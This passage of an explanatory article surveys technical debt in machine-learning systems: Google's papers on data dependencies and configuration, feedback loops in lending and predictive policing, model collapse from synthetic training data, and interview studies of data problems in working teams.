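| City | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Suburbs | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Villages | 55 minutes | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |

The errors now add up to ten minutes instead of five. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, because no team can improve its own model without harming the system. The order of repairs also matters. If the village team reacts first and cuts its correction to five minutes, its predictions will be wrong again as soon as the suburban team repairs its own model.

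The alternatives are to train one model with the area as an input, or to build a separate model for each area. With a single model, the three teams have to coordinate their changes. Separate models cost more to build, and each needs enough labelled deliveries from its own area.

### Undeclared consumers

A team can avoid a deadlock only if it knows who uses its model's output. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia model saves its risk scores to a shared file, and the bed planners write a program that counts patients with scores above 0.5 without telling the model's developers. The developers later find that the scores are too high and recalibrate them, so that a patient who used to score 0.5 now scores 0.2. They lower their own alarm threshold to match, so the alarms go off for the same patients as before. But the planners' program still uses the 0.5 cutoff, so it counts far fewer patients and reserves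 too few beds.

Undeclared consumers can also create feedback loops, if what they do with a score affects the model's future training data.

Google had already dealt with a similar problem in ordinary code. *Searching for Build Debt* (Morgenthaler, Gridnev and colleagues, 2012) calls it visibility debt. By default, any project could use the internal parts of any other, and owners often found out only when their changes broke someone else's program. In June 2011 the build team made new code private unless its owners chose otherwise. Some engineers had objected that this would discourage sharing and lead people to copy code. By February 2012, owners had explicitly set the visibility in more than 80% of the 2,000 newest build files, which list what a program needs. They had made 40% of the 2,000 public, and the build team saw no sign of widespread copying.

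Sculley and colleagues also recommend access restrictions for model outputs, or formal agreements about the service a consumer can expect. This causes some delay, since a new user has to ask first. They predict that without barriers, engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient.

### Unstable data dependencies

Even a declared dependency is risky when the input changes over time, for example when its owners retrain the model that produces it or update the lookup table that supplies it. Correcting such an input can harm the model that uses it as much as introducing a fault would.

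For example, an upstream model might estimate how likely people are to click on an advert. For one group of adverts its score is 0.6, but people click only 30% of the time. A second model takes this score as an input. Because it trained on real clicks, it has learned to halve the score, so it correctly predicts 0.3. The upstream team then corrects the score to 0.3. The second model still halves its input, so it now predicts 0.15, half the actual click rate.

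Both teams' tests can look fine. The upstream model's error has fallen from 0.3 to zero. The second model's team has changed nothing, and its saved test set still contains the upstream model's old scores, which the second model is right to halve.

Retraining may not repair the damage at once. A score of 0.3 corresponds to a click rate of 0.15 in records from before the correction and 0.3 in later records. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, a model that sees only the score will learn to predict 0.225 for that score. The team has to discard the old records or recalculate their scores with the corrected upstream model.

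Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping versions of the signal, so that the second model keeps using the old score until its team has tested and retrained it on the new one. In the meantime, someone has to keep the old upstream model running, and its scores grow stale. Their example is a table that sorts words into topics. A frozen copy would have no entry for a product launched last week.

### Underused data dependencies

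Some inputs add risk but almost no accuracy. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that changes its product numbering and gives its model both the old and the new numbers during the transition. New products have only a new number, but the model keeps relying on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products fail. A model trained without the old numbers would have been just as accurate.

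The table lists four ways in which such inputs get into a model, with invented examples.

| Kind of input | How it gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | A newer input makes it redundant, and nobody notices | A customer's region, after the team adds the full postcode |
| Bundled | The team tests a group of inputs together and keeps them all | Ten weather readings, of which only rainfall helps |
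| Tiny gain | The team accepts any improvement, however small | A purchased credit score that adds 0.1 points of accuracy |
| Correlated | The model relies on an input that accompanies the cause | A scanner mark that goes with pneumonia |

An input that slightly improves accuracy can lower it overall if the input sometimes fails. Suppose the purchased credit score adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy all year, but the supplier's service fails for one week and accuracy drops by ten points. Averaged over the year, that loss is 10/52, or about 0.19 points, which is more than the gain. The risk also grows with the number of inputs. If each of 20 inputs independently has a 5% chance per year of changing in a harmful way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Removing ten that the model does not need lowers this to 40%.

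Sculley and colleagues recommend finding such inputs by regularly retraining the model with each input left out in turn. For a model with 200 inputs, that means 200 extra training runs each time. The test can also mislead if two inputs carry the same information. Leaving out either one makes no difference, so both look useless, but removing both could seriously harm the model. It is safer to remove one and then repeat the test.

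### Compilers and data

The 2015 paper states that data dependencies have a similar capacity to code dependencies for building up debt, and may be harder to detect. This is more cautious than the section's heading, "Data dependencies cost more than code dependencies".

Code dependencies are easier to detect because a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, has to find every piece of code a program uses. Morgenthaler and colleagues describe how Google used its Java compiler to report where each piece of borrowed code came from. The build system used these reports to list every dependency that a project used but had not declared. Engineers could add the missing declarations and set the system to reject any new omission.

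A compiler does not check data in this way. A program typically reads a column of data by name, and it runs without error whether the column holds prices in dollars or in cents. In the advert example, the score kept the same name, format and range from 0 to 1, and only its relation to real clicks changed.

Tracing code also has limits. Google had more than half a million command-line flags, settings that switch parts of a program on or off. An automatic search of past use found 150,000 whose value had never changed and which might therefore be obsolete. Engineers evaluated about 6,000 of these and decided that around 60% were still needed. They removed 2,300, along with 272,000 lines of code. Google's experience supports the claim that tools make code dependencies easier to manage, but it doesn't show whether code or data dependencies take more work to maintain.

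For data, Sculley and colleagues recommend a similar graph of dependencies. Engineers annotate each data source and model input, and a program checks that every input has an annotation and that every chain of dependencies can be traced to its source. Google already ran such an index for its models for predicting advert clicks. It covered thousands of input signals and hundreds of active models, and engineers could use it to find every user of a signal before withdrawing it. Such an index takes work to keep up to date, and it doesn't show whether a signal's meaning has changed.

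### Glue code and pipeline jungles

Much of a learned system is ordinary code that moves data around. Developers often use a general-purpose learning package and write glue code, which converts their data into the form the package requires and its results back. This code makes the package hard to replace. If 30 programs each contain their own conversion code, switching to a better package means rewriting that code in all 30. Sculley and colleagues suggest putting the package behind a common interface, so that only the interface has to change. They think writing a new learning program is sometimes less work than adapting a general one.

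A pipeline jungle is glue code for preparing data that has grown without a plan. Each new data source brings another download, another step that joins two tables and another intermediate file. Small faults add up. If each of ten steps silently loses 1% of the records, only 90.4% reach the model, and the missing records may be mostly of one kind, such as customers with unusual addresses. Testing one step at a time may not reveal this, and tests of the whole pipeline are expensive. Sculley and colleagues propose redesigning data collection and preparation as a whole, which they admit is a major investment. They also suspect that separating researchers from engineers causes much of the trouble, and recommend putting both on the same team.

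Experiments also create technical debt. The quickest way to try an idea is often to add a branch to the live program and a setting that switches it on. Twenty such branches allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰), too many to test. Sculley and colleagues cite the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code of this kind ran unexpectedly. This is the only loss in the paper with a dollar figure, and it involved ordinary trading software, not a learned model.

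### Configuration debt

The 2015 abstract adds configuration to the risks that the 2014 abstract lists. A model's configuration specifies which inputs it uses, which records it trains on and how it learns. In a mature system, the configuration can have more lines than the code, yet Sculley and colleagues had seen researchers and engineers treat it as an afterthought.

The papers give mundane examples of data problems. One input was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September. Another does not exist for dates before 7 October. A third is unavailable in live use, so the system must use two others instead. Suppose an engineer trains a new model on 90 days of data and forgets to exclude the four bad days. About 4.4% of the training records then contain a wrong value. The program runs without an error, and if the test data includes the same days, the score may look normal.

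Sculley and colleagues want engineers to write each configuration as a small change from an earlier one, so that a reviewer can see how two models differ. They also want configurations to be reviewed like code, with automatic checks of basic facts such as the number of inputs. These measures take little work compared with rebuilding a pipeline. But a reviewer will notice a missing exclusion only if someone has recorded that the data from the four days are bad.

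Cut-offs are part of the configuration, and developers often set them by hand. Retraining a model may shift its scores, so the old cut-off may no longer suit them. The chest X-ray classifier that missed nearly all edema at Stanford had a similar problem, although the cause was a change of hospital, not retraining. Sculley and colleagues recommend learning cut-offs from held-out data, which requires recent labels.

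### How strong the evidence is

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) draws on Google's experience with live systems, and all ten of its authors worked there. It does not report how many models had each problem, how many hours the repairs took, or how the maintenance work compares with that for ordinary software. Google in 2015 was also unusual in how many models it ran and how many teams shared data. A company with one model and one data source is less likely to have undeclared consumers or correction cascades, though its inputs can still change without warning.

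The wording grew more confident between the two papers, but neither abstract mentions any measurements. Sculley and colleagues called it "remarkably easy" to incur massive maintenance costs in 2014 and "common" in 2015. In *Article Review*, the blogger laszlo quotes a passage from the 2014 paper that begins "We argue here" that data dependencies can build up debt. The corresponding sentence in the 2015 paper begins "We have found".

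Sculley and colleagues also did not measure the best-known number in the paper. They write that a mature system "might end up being (at most) 5% machine learning code", with at least 95% glue code, but do not mention counting lines in any system. They use the figure to argue that writing a new program can cost less than adapting a package. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) repeats the 95% but credits the Google paper, so it is not a second estimate. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) treats the credit-card metaphor in the 2014 paper's title as a statistic, referring to estimates that technical debt in machine learning accrues at a rate comparable to a high-interest credit card's.

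Sculley and colleagues concede that the debt metaphor provides no strict metric, and offer questions instead, such as how precisely a team can measure the effect of a change and how quickly a new colleague can get up to speed. They also warn that moving fast is not evidence of low debt, because the full effects of debt appear only later. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to refute, since a team's pace can then count as evidence for debt but not against it.

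The mechanisms themselves need less evidence. If the second model in the advert example has learned to halve its input, a reader can work out what a correction will do. The papers don't establish how often such cases occur or how much they cost, and finding out would require data from many teams.

### Objections to the metaphor

In a talk transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Cunningham objects to bloggers who take technical debt to mean writing poor code now and tidying it later. He meant releasing code that reflects an incomplete understanding but is clean, so that it is easier to rewrite as understanding improves. Under his definition, an undocumented pipeline jungle is bad work rather than debt. A model built before anyone knew which inputs mattered would be debt, provided its developers later removed the useless ones.

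Managers and engineers may also understand the word "debt" differently. According to *Unintended associations of the technical debt metaphor* (2017), engineers think of technical debt as something that makes their work harder, while managers think of financial debt, which is useful when a company handles it responsibly. An engineer who warns that a model is "in debt" may therefore alarm managers less than intended.

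Financial debt also has terms that the borrower knows from the start. *Organizational culture and technical debt* points out that a lender sets the interest rate, or the rules for changing it, when making the loan, whereas each piece of technical debt behaves like a separate loan on its own terms. An unstable signal fits the metaphor especially badly because it may cause no harm for three years and then ruin a model's predictions overnight. Relying on one is more like going without insurance than paying interest.

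*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that "debt" wrongly implies that a clean, debt-free state is possible. On this view, dependence on data and feedback between a model and the world are inherent to applied machine learning. This seems right about entanglement, which developers can reduce but not eliminate, because a model that combines related inputs has to weigh them against one another. The argument is less convincing for unused inputs, undeclared consumers and abandoned experiments. A team can remove those and lower its maintenance costs, so the comparison to debt fits them well.

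Other replies accept the list of problems and look for better remedies or measurements. *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt*, a section-by-section commentary on the 2015 paper, recommends tools that explain a model's predictions. In the advert example, such a tool could show that the second model relies heavily on the upstream score, but not that the upstream team is about to correct it. Google later tried to measure technical debt by asking its engineers about it. Jaspan and Green (2023), in *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt*, report that the company's engineering leads had wondered whether the term was just a catch-all for anything engineers dislike. The company now surveys engineers quarterly, according to DX's *How Google Measures and Manages Tech Debt*, and those who work on machine learning report different kinds of debt from those who maintain back-end services.

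### Feature stores, lineage tools and pretrained models

Companies can now buy tools for some of the problems Google described. A feature store is a shared database of model inputs. A team defines an input once, and models use it from the store in training and in live use. If the store keeps versions, the upstream team in the advert example can publish its corrected score as version 2, while the second model stays on version 1 until its developers retrain it. Lineage tools record which tables, inputs and models derive from which others, so the upstream team can see what depends on its score before changing it.

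These tools make data dependencies easier to trace than they were in 2015, but only for data that passes through them. A planner who copies risk scores into a spreadsheet is still an undeclared consumer. The tools also depend on people using them properly. If the upstream team corrects its score without creating a new version, the second model's predictions go wrong even though the lineage record is still accurate. Detecting this error requires testing the values themselves.

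Deep networks learn many of their own features from raw text or images, so developers have fewer hand-made inputs to maintain. But Arpteg and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a developer who reuses someone else's pretrained network also depends on a model that others train separately and may change. In 2020, *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* still described the understanding of technical debt specific to deep learning as being at an early stage.

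Typically, a company uses an outside network to turn each document into a list of 1,000 numbers, then trains its own classifiers on those lists. A new version of the network may arrange the numbers completely differently. The old classifiers would then produce nonsense, and the company would have to reprocess every stored document and retrain each classifier. It can keep using the old version for a time, as Sculley and colleagues advise for unstable signals, but if the network runs on its developer's servers, the developer decides when to withdraw that version. Similarly, when a developer replaces a language model that grades answers or labels training data, the standard behind the grades or labels may change, so that scores from before and after are no longer comparable.

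Agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, add another kind of dependency. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) notes that an agent's model outputs can trigger actions in other programs and enter the agent's memory. An agent that has stored a wrong click rate may keep using it after the upstream team corrects the score, so whoever fixes the source also has to find the copies.

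## Systems that produce their own training data

A model's data can change because another team alters a source or because of what the model itself does. When a shop's model chooses which products to display, the shop records clicks only on those products, and the next version of the model learns from those clicks. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world, for instance through users or a market.

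Both kinds of loop make it hard to predict before release how a model will behave, because the model has not yet affected the data it is tested on. Loops that act slowly, for example when a team rarely updates its model, are especially hard to notice.

### Hidden loops

The 2015 debt paper describes a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. If the product system improves and visitors start buying without reading the reviews, the review system records fewer clicks. Retraining then changes which reviews it shows, and the new reviews change which products people click on. Unlike an undeclared consumer, which reads the output of the model it depends on, these two systems need not exchange any data, so an index of data dependencies would not reveal the link.

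The other example is a pair of stock-market models at two investment companies. If a bug makes one model sell a share heavily, the price falls, and the other model may start selling too. Both companies later train on price records that include the fall.

### Loans that nobody made

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which examples get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts face the same problem with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

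Suppose a lender rejects any group whose estimated default rate is above 10%. Salaried and self-employed applicants both default 5% of the time, but the lender has made only ten loans to self-employed people, and by bad luck two of the ten defaulted. (At a true rate of 5%, two or more defaults in ten loans happen about 9% of the time.) Each year, 1,000 people from each group apply.

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
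|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Loans on record at the start | 1,000 | 10 |
| Estimated default rate at the start | 5% | 20% |
| Loans on record after five years | 6,000 | 10 |
| Estimated default rate after five years | 5% | 20% |

Retraining never changes the estimate for self-employed people, because the lender makes no new loans to them. Testing on held-out loans doesn't reveal the error either, because nearly all of those loans went to salaried people, for whom the estimate is right.

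Retraining corrects the opposite mistake. If a group's true default rate were 20% but none of its first ten borrowers had defaulted, the lender would accept the next 1,000 applicants and see about 200 defaults. Retraining therefore removes errors that lead to too many loans but not those that lead to too few.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry in microlending data he worked with as a graduate student. Repayment records could be used to check an AI system's decision to reject someone the loan officers had accepted, but there were no such records for people the officers had rejected and the system would have accepted. If officers reject 40% of applicants and the AI system would accept a quarter of those, nobody knows whether that quarter, 10% of all applicants, would have repaid. Without further assumptions,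 an evaluation has to allow for any default rate among them from 0% to 100%.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the applicants it had accepted. Tests on past borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the people the model rated safest would default. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was 21%. The model also performed worse than one trained on the outcomes of all applicants, with a default rate six percentage points higher on average.

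The researchers also had real microloan data that included a sample of loans granted at random. On these data, AUC estimates based only on accepted applicants were typically off by 0.12.

### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then discover new incidents only where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this loop with an urn model, a standard tool of probability theory. The simplest version has one patrol and two districts, A and B:

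1. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the patrol goes: to A if it is red, to B if it is black. The ball then goes back in the urn.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The patrol goes to A on about 60% of days and so finds about 60% of its incidents there, which seems to confirm the original records. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has a mean of 60%. A has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of the patrols. A larger set of starting records makes the error more likely to persist. With 600 red balls and 400 black ones,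 A's share nearly always settles between 57% and 63%, although the correct share is 50%.

If the chances of finding a crime are 10% in one district and 11% in the other, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second district. But starting from 100 records for each district, the second district's share of patrols reaches 60% only after about 14,000 more recorded incidents, on average, which would take a single daily patrol more than three centuries. The imbalance grows much faster if old records expire. PredPol, the commercial program that Ensign and colleagues studied, gives recent incidents more weight and trains on a limited period.

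The researchers ran the urn model on two districts of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of actual drug use. The busier district had 56.7% of the drug use, but when each record had a 1% chance of expiring each day, the model eventually sent all patrols to that district.

Incidents that residents report reduce the error, because they don't depend on where patrols go. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at the true rate in every district, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

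Their correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols visit. Suppose that over 1,000 days the patrol spends 900 in A and 100 in B, and finds 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine from each, which matches the equal crime rates. In general, if the patrol goes to A with probability s, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime, the rates of new records after the correction are

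A: s × λ_A × (1 − s)

B: (1 − s) × λ_B × s

The ratio between them is λ_A/λ_B, whatever the value of s. In simulations, the corrected urn settled at the right shares. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs in the same way, its predictions still varied widely, but around the right shares.

### What it costs to break a loop

Discarding records throws away 82 of the 100 incidents in the example above. An alternative is to keep every incident and divide each count by the probability of a visit, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. This weighting adds noise. The figure for B rests on ten incidents that each count ten times, so its standard error is about 30, compared with 10 for A.

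Weighting can't help the lender in the earlier example, because its probability of accepting a self-employed applicant is zero. On Kozodoi and colleagues' real data, weighting did not improve AUC estimates. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions.

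Making some decisions at random gives every applicant a nonzero probability of acceptance. If the lender accepts a random 5% of the self-employed applicants it would otherwise reject, it makes 50 more loans in a year and sees two or three defaults. Its estimate of the group's default rate then falls from 20% to about 7.5%, below the cut-off. But if the group's true default rate were 20%, the same 50 loans would produce about ten defaults. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 loans that the German lender Kreditech granted without scoring the applicants, which had a default rate 1.7 times that of its normally accepted loans.

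Random decisions may be unacceptable in bail or medicine. D'Amour describes a milder option, which is to assign cases at random to two systems in which people still make the decisions. Loan applications, for example, could go at random to officers with a strict rubric or officers with a lenient one. The combined records narrow the range of possible error rates for an AI system more than either set of records would alone.

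Lenders can also estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues drew them at random many times, using the risks an existing model predicted, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. Using inferred outcomes for training helped less. Their best method lowered the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Five of the eight other methods did worse overall than ignoring rejected applicants.

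Sculley and colleagues suggest using some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. A shop might show 1% of its visitors products in random order. If 3% of those visitors buy something, compared with 5% of the others, the shop loses about 0.4% of its sales. In return, it gets clicks that the model did not shape, but from only 10,000 of every million visitors. The system that selects reviews still affects those visitors, so breaking a hidden loop requires both teams to exempt the same visitors from their systems.

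In theory, the right solution to a direct feedback loop is a bandit algorithm, which balances choosing the action that looks best against trying others to learn about them. Sculley and colleagues warn that such algorithms may not scale to the number of possible actions in real systems. A shop with a million products would need a billion displays to show each one 1,000 times.

### Models trained on model output

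Text written by language models ends up on the web, where developers collect data to train later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when this repeats over many generations. They describe model collapse, in which models first lose rare content and later produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

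The main cause is sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents would have no way to learn about the disease. Imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent add further errors.

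Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where lower perplexity means better prediction. When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

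In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write new stories, and trained the next model on either the new stories alone or the new stories and the earlier data. Test loss rose when the new stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Dataset size alone did not explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the training set grew by the same amount but contained only model output.

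For linear regression, the researchers derived the expected test error after n generations:

replacing data: c × n

accumulating data: c × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

Here c is the error of the first model. After ten generations, the error is 10c if new data replaces old data, but 1.55c if data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times c, because generation i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data and its noise therefore adds only c/i² to the squared error.

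The results were less clear for other kinds of model. Loss stayed roughly constant for a model of molecular shapes, but a model that generated faces slowly got worse even with accumulated data, losing details such as glasses. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some original data prevented most of the damage.

### Filtered synthetic data

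Developers can keep old data when they add new text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably including both human and machine-written text. Developers also rarely use synthetic data unfiltered, according to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They typically remove poor examples using another model, an automatic check or human reviewers.

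Yi and colleagues tested filtering on a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real images. In each round, a second network, trained on 60,000 real images, picked the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for retraining. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. The filter supplied information from real images that the generator had never seen, so the improvement depended on outside data.

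The same study proved, for linear regression, that repeated filtering moves a model towards the filter's own estimate of the correct value. Suppose the true value is 100, the model starts at 110, the filter's estimate is 98, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the filter's. The model's next four estimates are 104, 101, 99.5 and 98.75, and later ones approach 98. The error falls from 10 to 0.5 in three rounds, then rises towards 2. A developer who stopped checking against real data after the early gains would not see the error rise again.

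Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and newly written "textbooks" alone were worse. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Some of the gain may come from cleaning, because the researchers compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text.

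Other theorists are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Kang and colleagues reply that such results rely on simplified mathematical models and small language experiments. Their fitted curves predict a lower final loss for every mixture than for web text alone, but the curves are extrapolated from models with at most three billion parameters.

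Current practice therefore looks more like adding filtered synthetic data to existing data than like replacing that data, which causes collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a filtered subset of synthetic data outperformed models trained on a full human-written dataset. There is less evidence on long-term effects. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, and they judged models mainly by average loss, which can improve even while rare content disappears.

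## What studies of working teams found

The Google engineers who described hidden technical debt drew on their own experience and published no counts of how often the problems occurred. Other researchers have since interviewed and surveyed people who build machine-learning systems, and searched project code for comments where programmers admit to shortcuts. They found that data problems are common, but their studies mostly record what people said or wrote rather than measure the problems' effects.

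### Machine learning at Microsoft

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, studied teams at Microsoft. They interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI, of whom 551 (about 13%) replied.

The researchers divide the work into nine stages: setting requirements, collecting data, cleaning data, labelling, preparing input features, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Teams usually return to earlier stages as they work. For instance, if monitoring shows that live data differ from the training data, a team may have to collect more data.

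The questionnaire asked people to describe their challenges in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. They then divided 308 respondents into three groups by years of experience with AI. The table ranks some of the challenges by how often each group mentioned them, with 1 as the most frequent.

| Challenge | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
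| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 (tied) | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Problems with education become less common as people gain experience, but problems with data do not. The most experienced group mentioned data 60% more often than the least experienced group, perhaps because experienced people get the harder work. The data category combines four problems, which gives it an advantage in the ranking over narrower categories such as tools. The ranking also counts mentions, so a challenge that mildly annoys many people could rank above one that ruins a few projects.

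Amershi and colleagues name three ways in which machine learning differs from ordinary software, and put data management first. Programmers have good tools for tracking versions of code, but datasets rarely come with a written description of their columns, and their format can change several times a day. One team dealt with this by tagging each model with the data it was trained on, and each dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. Arpteg and colleagues, who took part in seven deep-learning projects, write that a team may need to record the hardware, platform, code, settings, data and state of the model to repeat an experiment.

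Models are also harder to reuse than code. An engineer can copy a software library and edit it, but adapting a model to a new kind of input may require retraining, new data and skills that many programmers lack. They are harder to keep separate from one another, too. Improving one model can make the whole system worse, even if different teams built the parts and kept their code apart.

This last point matches the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, but it isn't fully independent support, because Amershi and colleagues cite the 2015 paper and use its vocabulary. They also didn't survey teams that build ordinary software, so the three differences rest on their own judgement and their respondents' opinions. Wan, Xia and colleagues, in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, set out to compare the two kinds of work. They too relied on what developers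 reported, interviewing 14 people and surveying 342 more in 26 countries, and they found significant differences in requirements, design, testing and process.

### How common data cascades are

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) looked at what happens when data problems go unnoticed. The paper uses the term data cascade for a chain of growing downstream harms that starts from an early data problem.

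The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US, and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria. All of them applied AI in fields where mistakes can hurt people or animals, such as cancer diagnosis, farming, lending and landslide detection. More than half worked at start-ups.

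In the interviews, 92% of participants (49 people) reported at least one data cascade, and 45.3% (24 people) reported two or more in a single project. The table shows the share who reported each of four triggers.

| Trigger | Everyone (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpredictable physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
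| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The most common trigger was a form of distribution shift in which teams trained their models on clean data and then used them on data from cameras and sensors in the field. Models for detecting eye disease failed when images had small specks of dust on them. A system for detecting traffic violations stopped working after wind and rain moved the cameras slightly. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use.

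Poor documentation was the least common trigger, but its effects could be serious. A medical robotics team in the US lost four months of data because its records lacked essential details and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. By contrast, field notes that included the time of a lunch break helped an aquaculture team save a large part of a dataset that would have been hard to collect again.

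All of these rates count people who described such an event, and nobody checked their accounts against project records. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories, but the team did not measure how often the two agreed. The interviewers asked directly about data quality and its later effects, which probably brought out more such stories than an open question would have. The regional figures are also based on very few people. The 12.5% in the US column represents two interviewees.

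The definition is also broad, covering everything from wasted effort to harm to patients. The 92% figure is good evidence that most people who work in these fields have met the problem at least once. It does not mean that 92% of projects fail or even have a cascade.

### Missing records in a poaching model

One interviewee worked on a model in India that predicted where poachers might strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The team then worked with them more closely and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The problem arose because the team knew too little about the field.

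The patrollers were already short of resources. If they followed the model, they risked patrolling some areas too heavily while poachers moved to others. The interview describes this as a danger but does not report how many animals, if any, were lost.

An ordinary test could easily have missed the fault. Suppose poachers attack 100 times, 30 times near roads and 70 times deep in the forest, and only the roadside attacks enter the records. A model that flags only roadside locations can predict every recorded attack in the test set, although it misses 70% of all attacks. If patrols go to the locations it flags, they will also find new evidence mainly near roads, as in the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues described in predictive policing.

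The team found the error because the patrollers knew something that wasn't in the data. Sambasivan and colleagues report that developers usually brought in such experts only to collect data or to help when something had gone wrong. They think involving these experts earlier and more continuously could have prevented many cascades.

### Why data work gets neglected

Sambasivan and colleagues blame the cascades on incentives. Most of the people they interviewed knew that data quality mattered, but a new model can lead to a publication and a better job, while an improvement to a dataset is hard to measure and rarely earns credit. Clients also wanted impressive results quickly and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. Training adds to the problem because university courses mostly use clean, ready-made datasets, while 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

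The people who collect the data often have even less reason to care about its quality. Nurses, patrollers and farmers did this work on top of their usual jobs, often without adequate pay. The founder of a health start-up recalled a community health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data was good, and eventually lost motivation. In another health project, doctors ended tests early, and 25% to 30% of the recordings were too short to use. Field staff collecting data for a wildlife researcher often forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded a position every hour, when the model needed one every five minutes.

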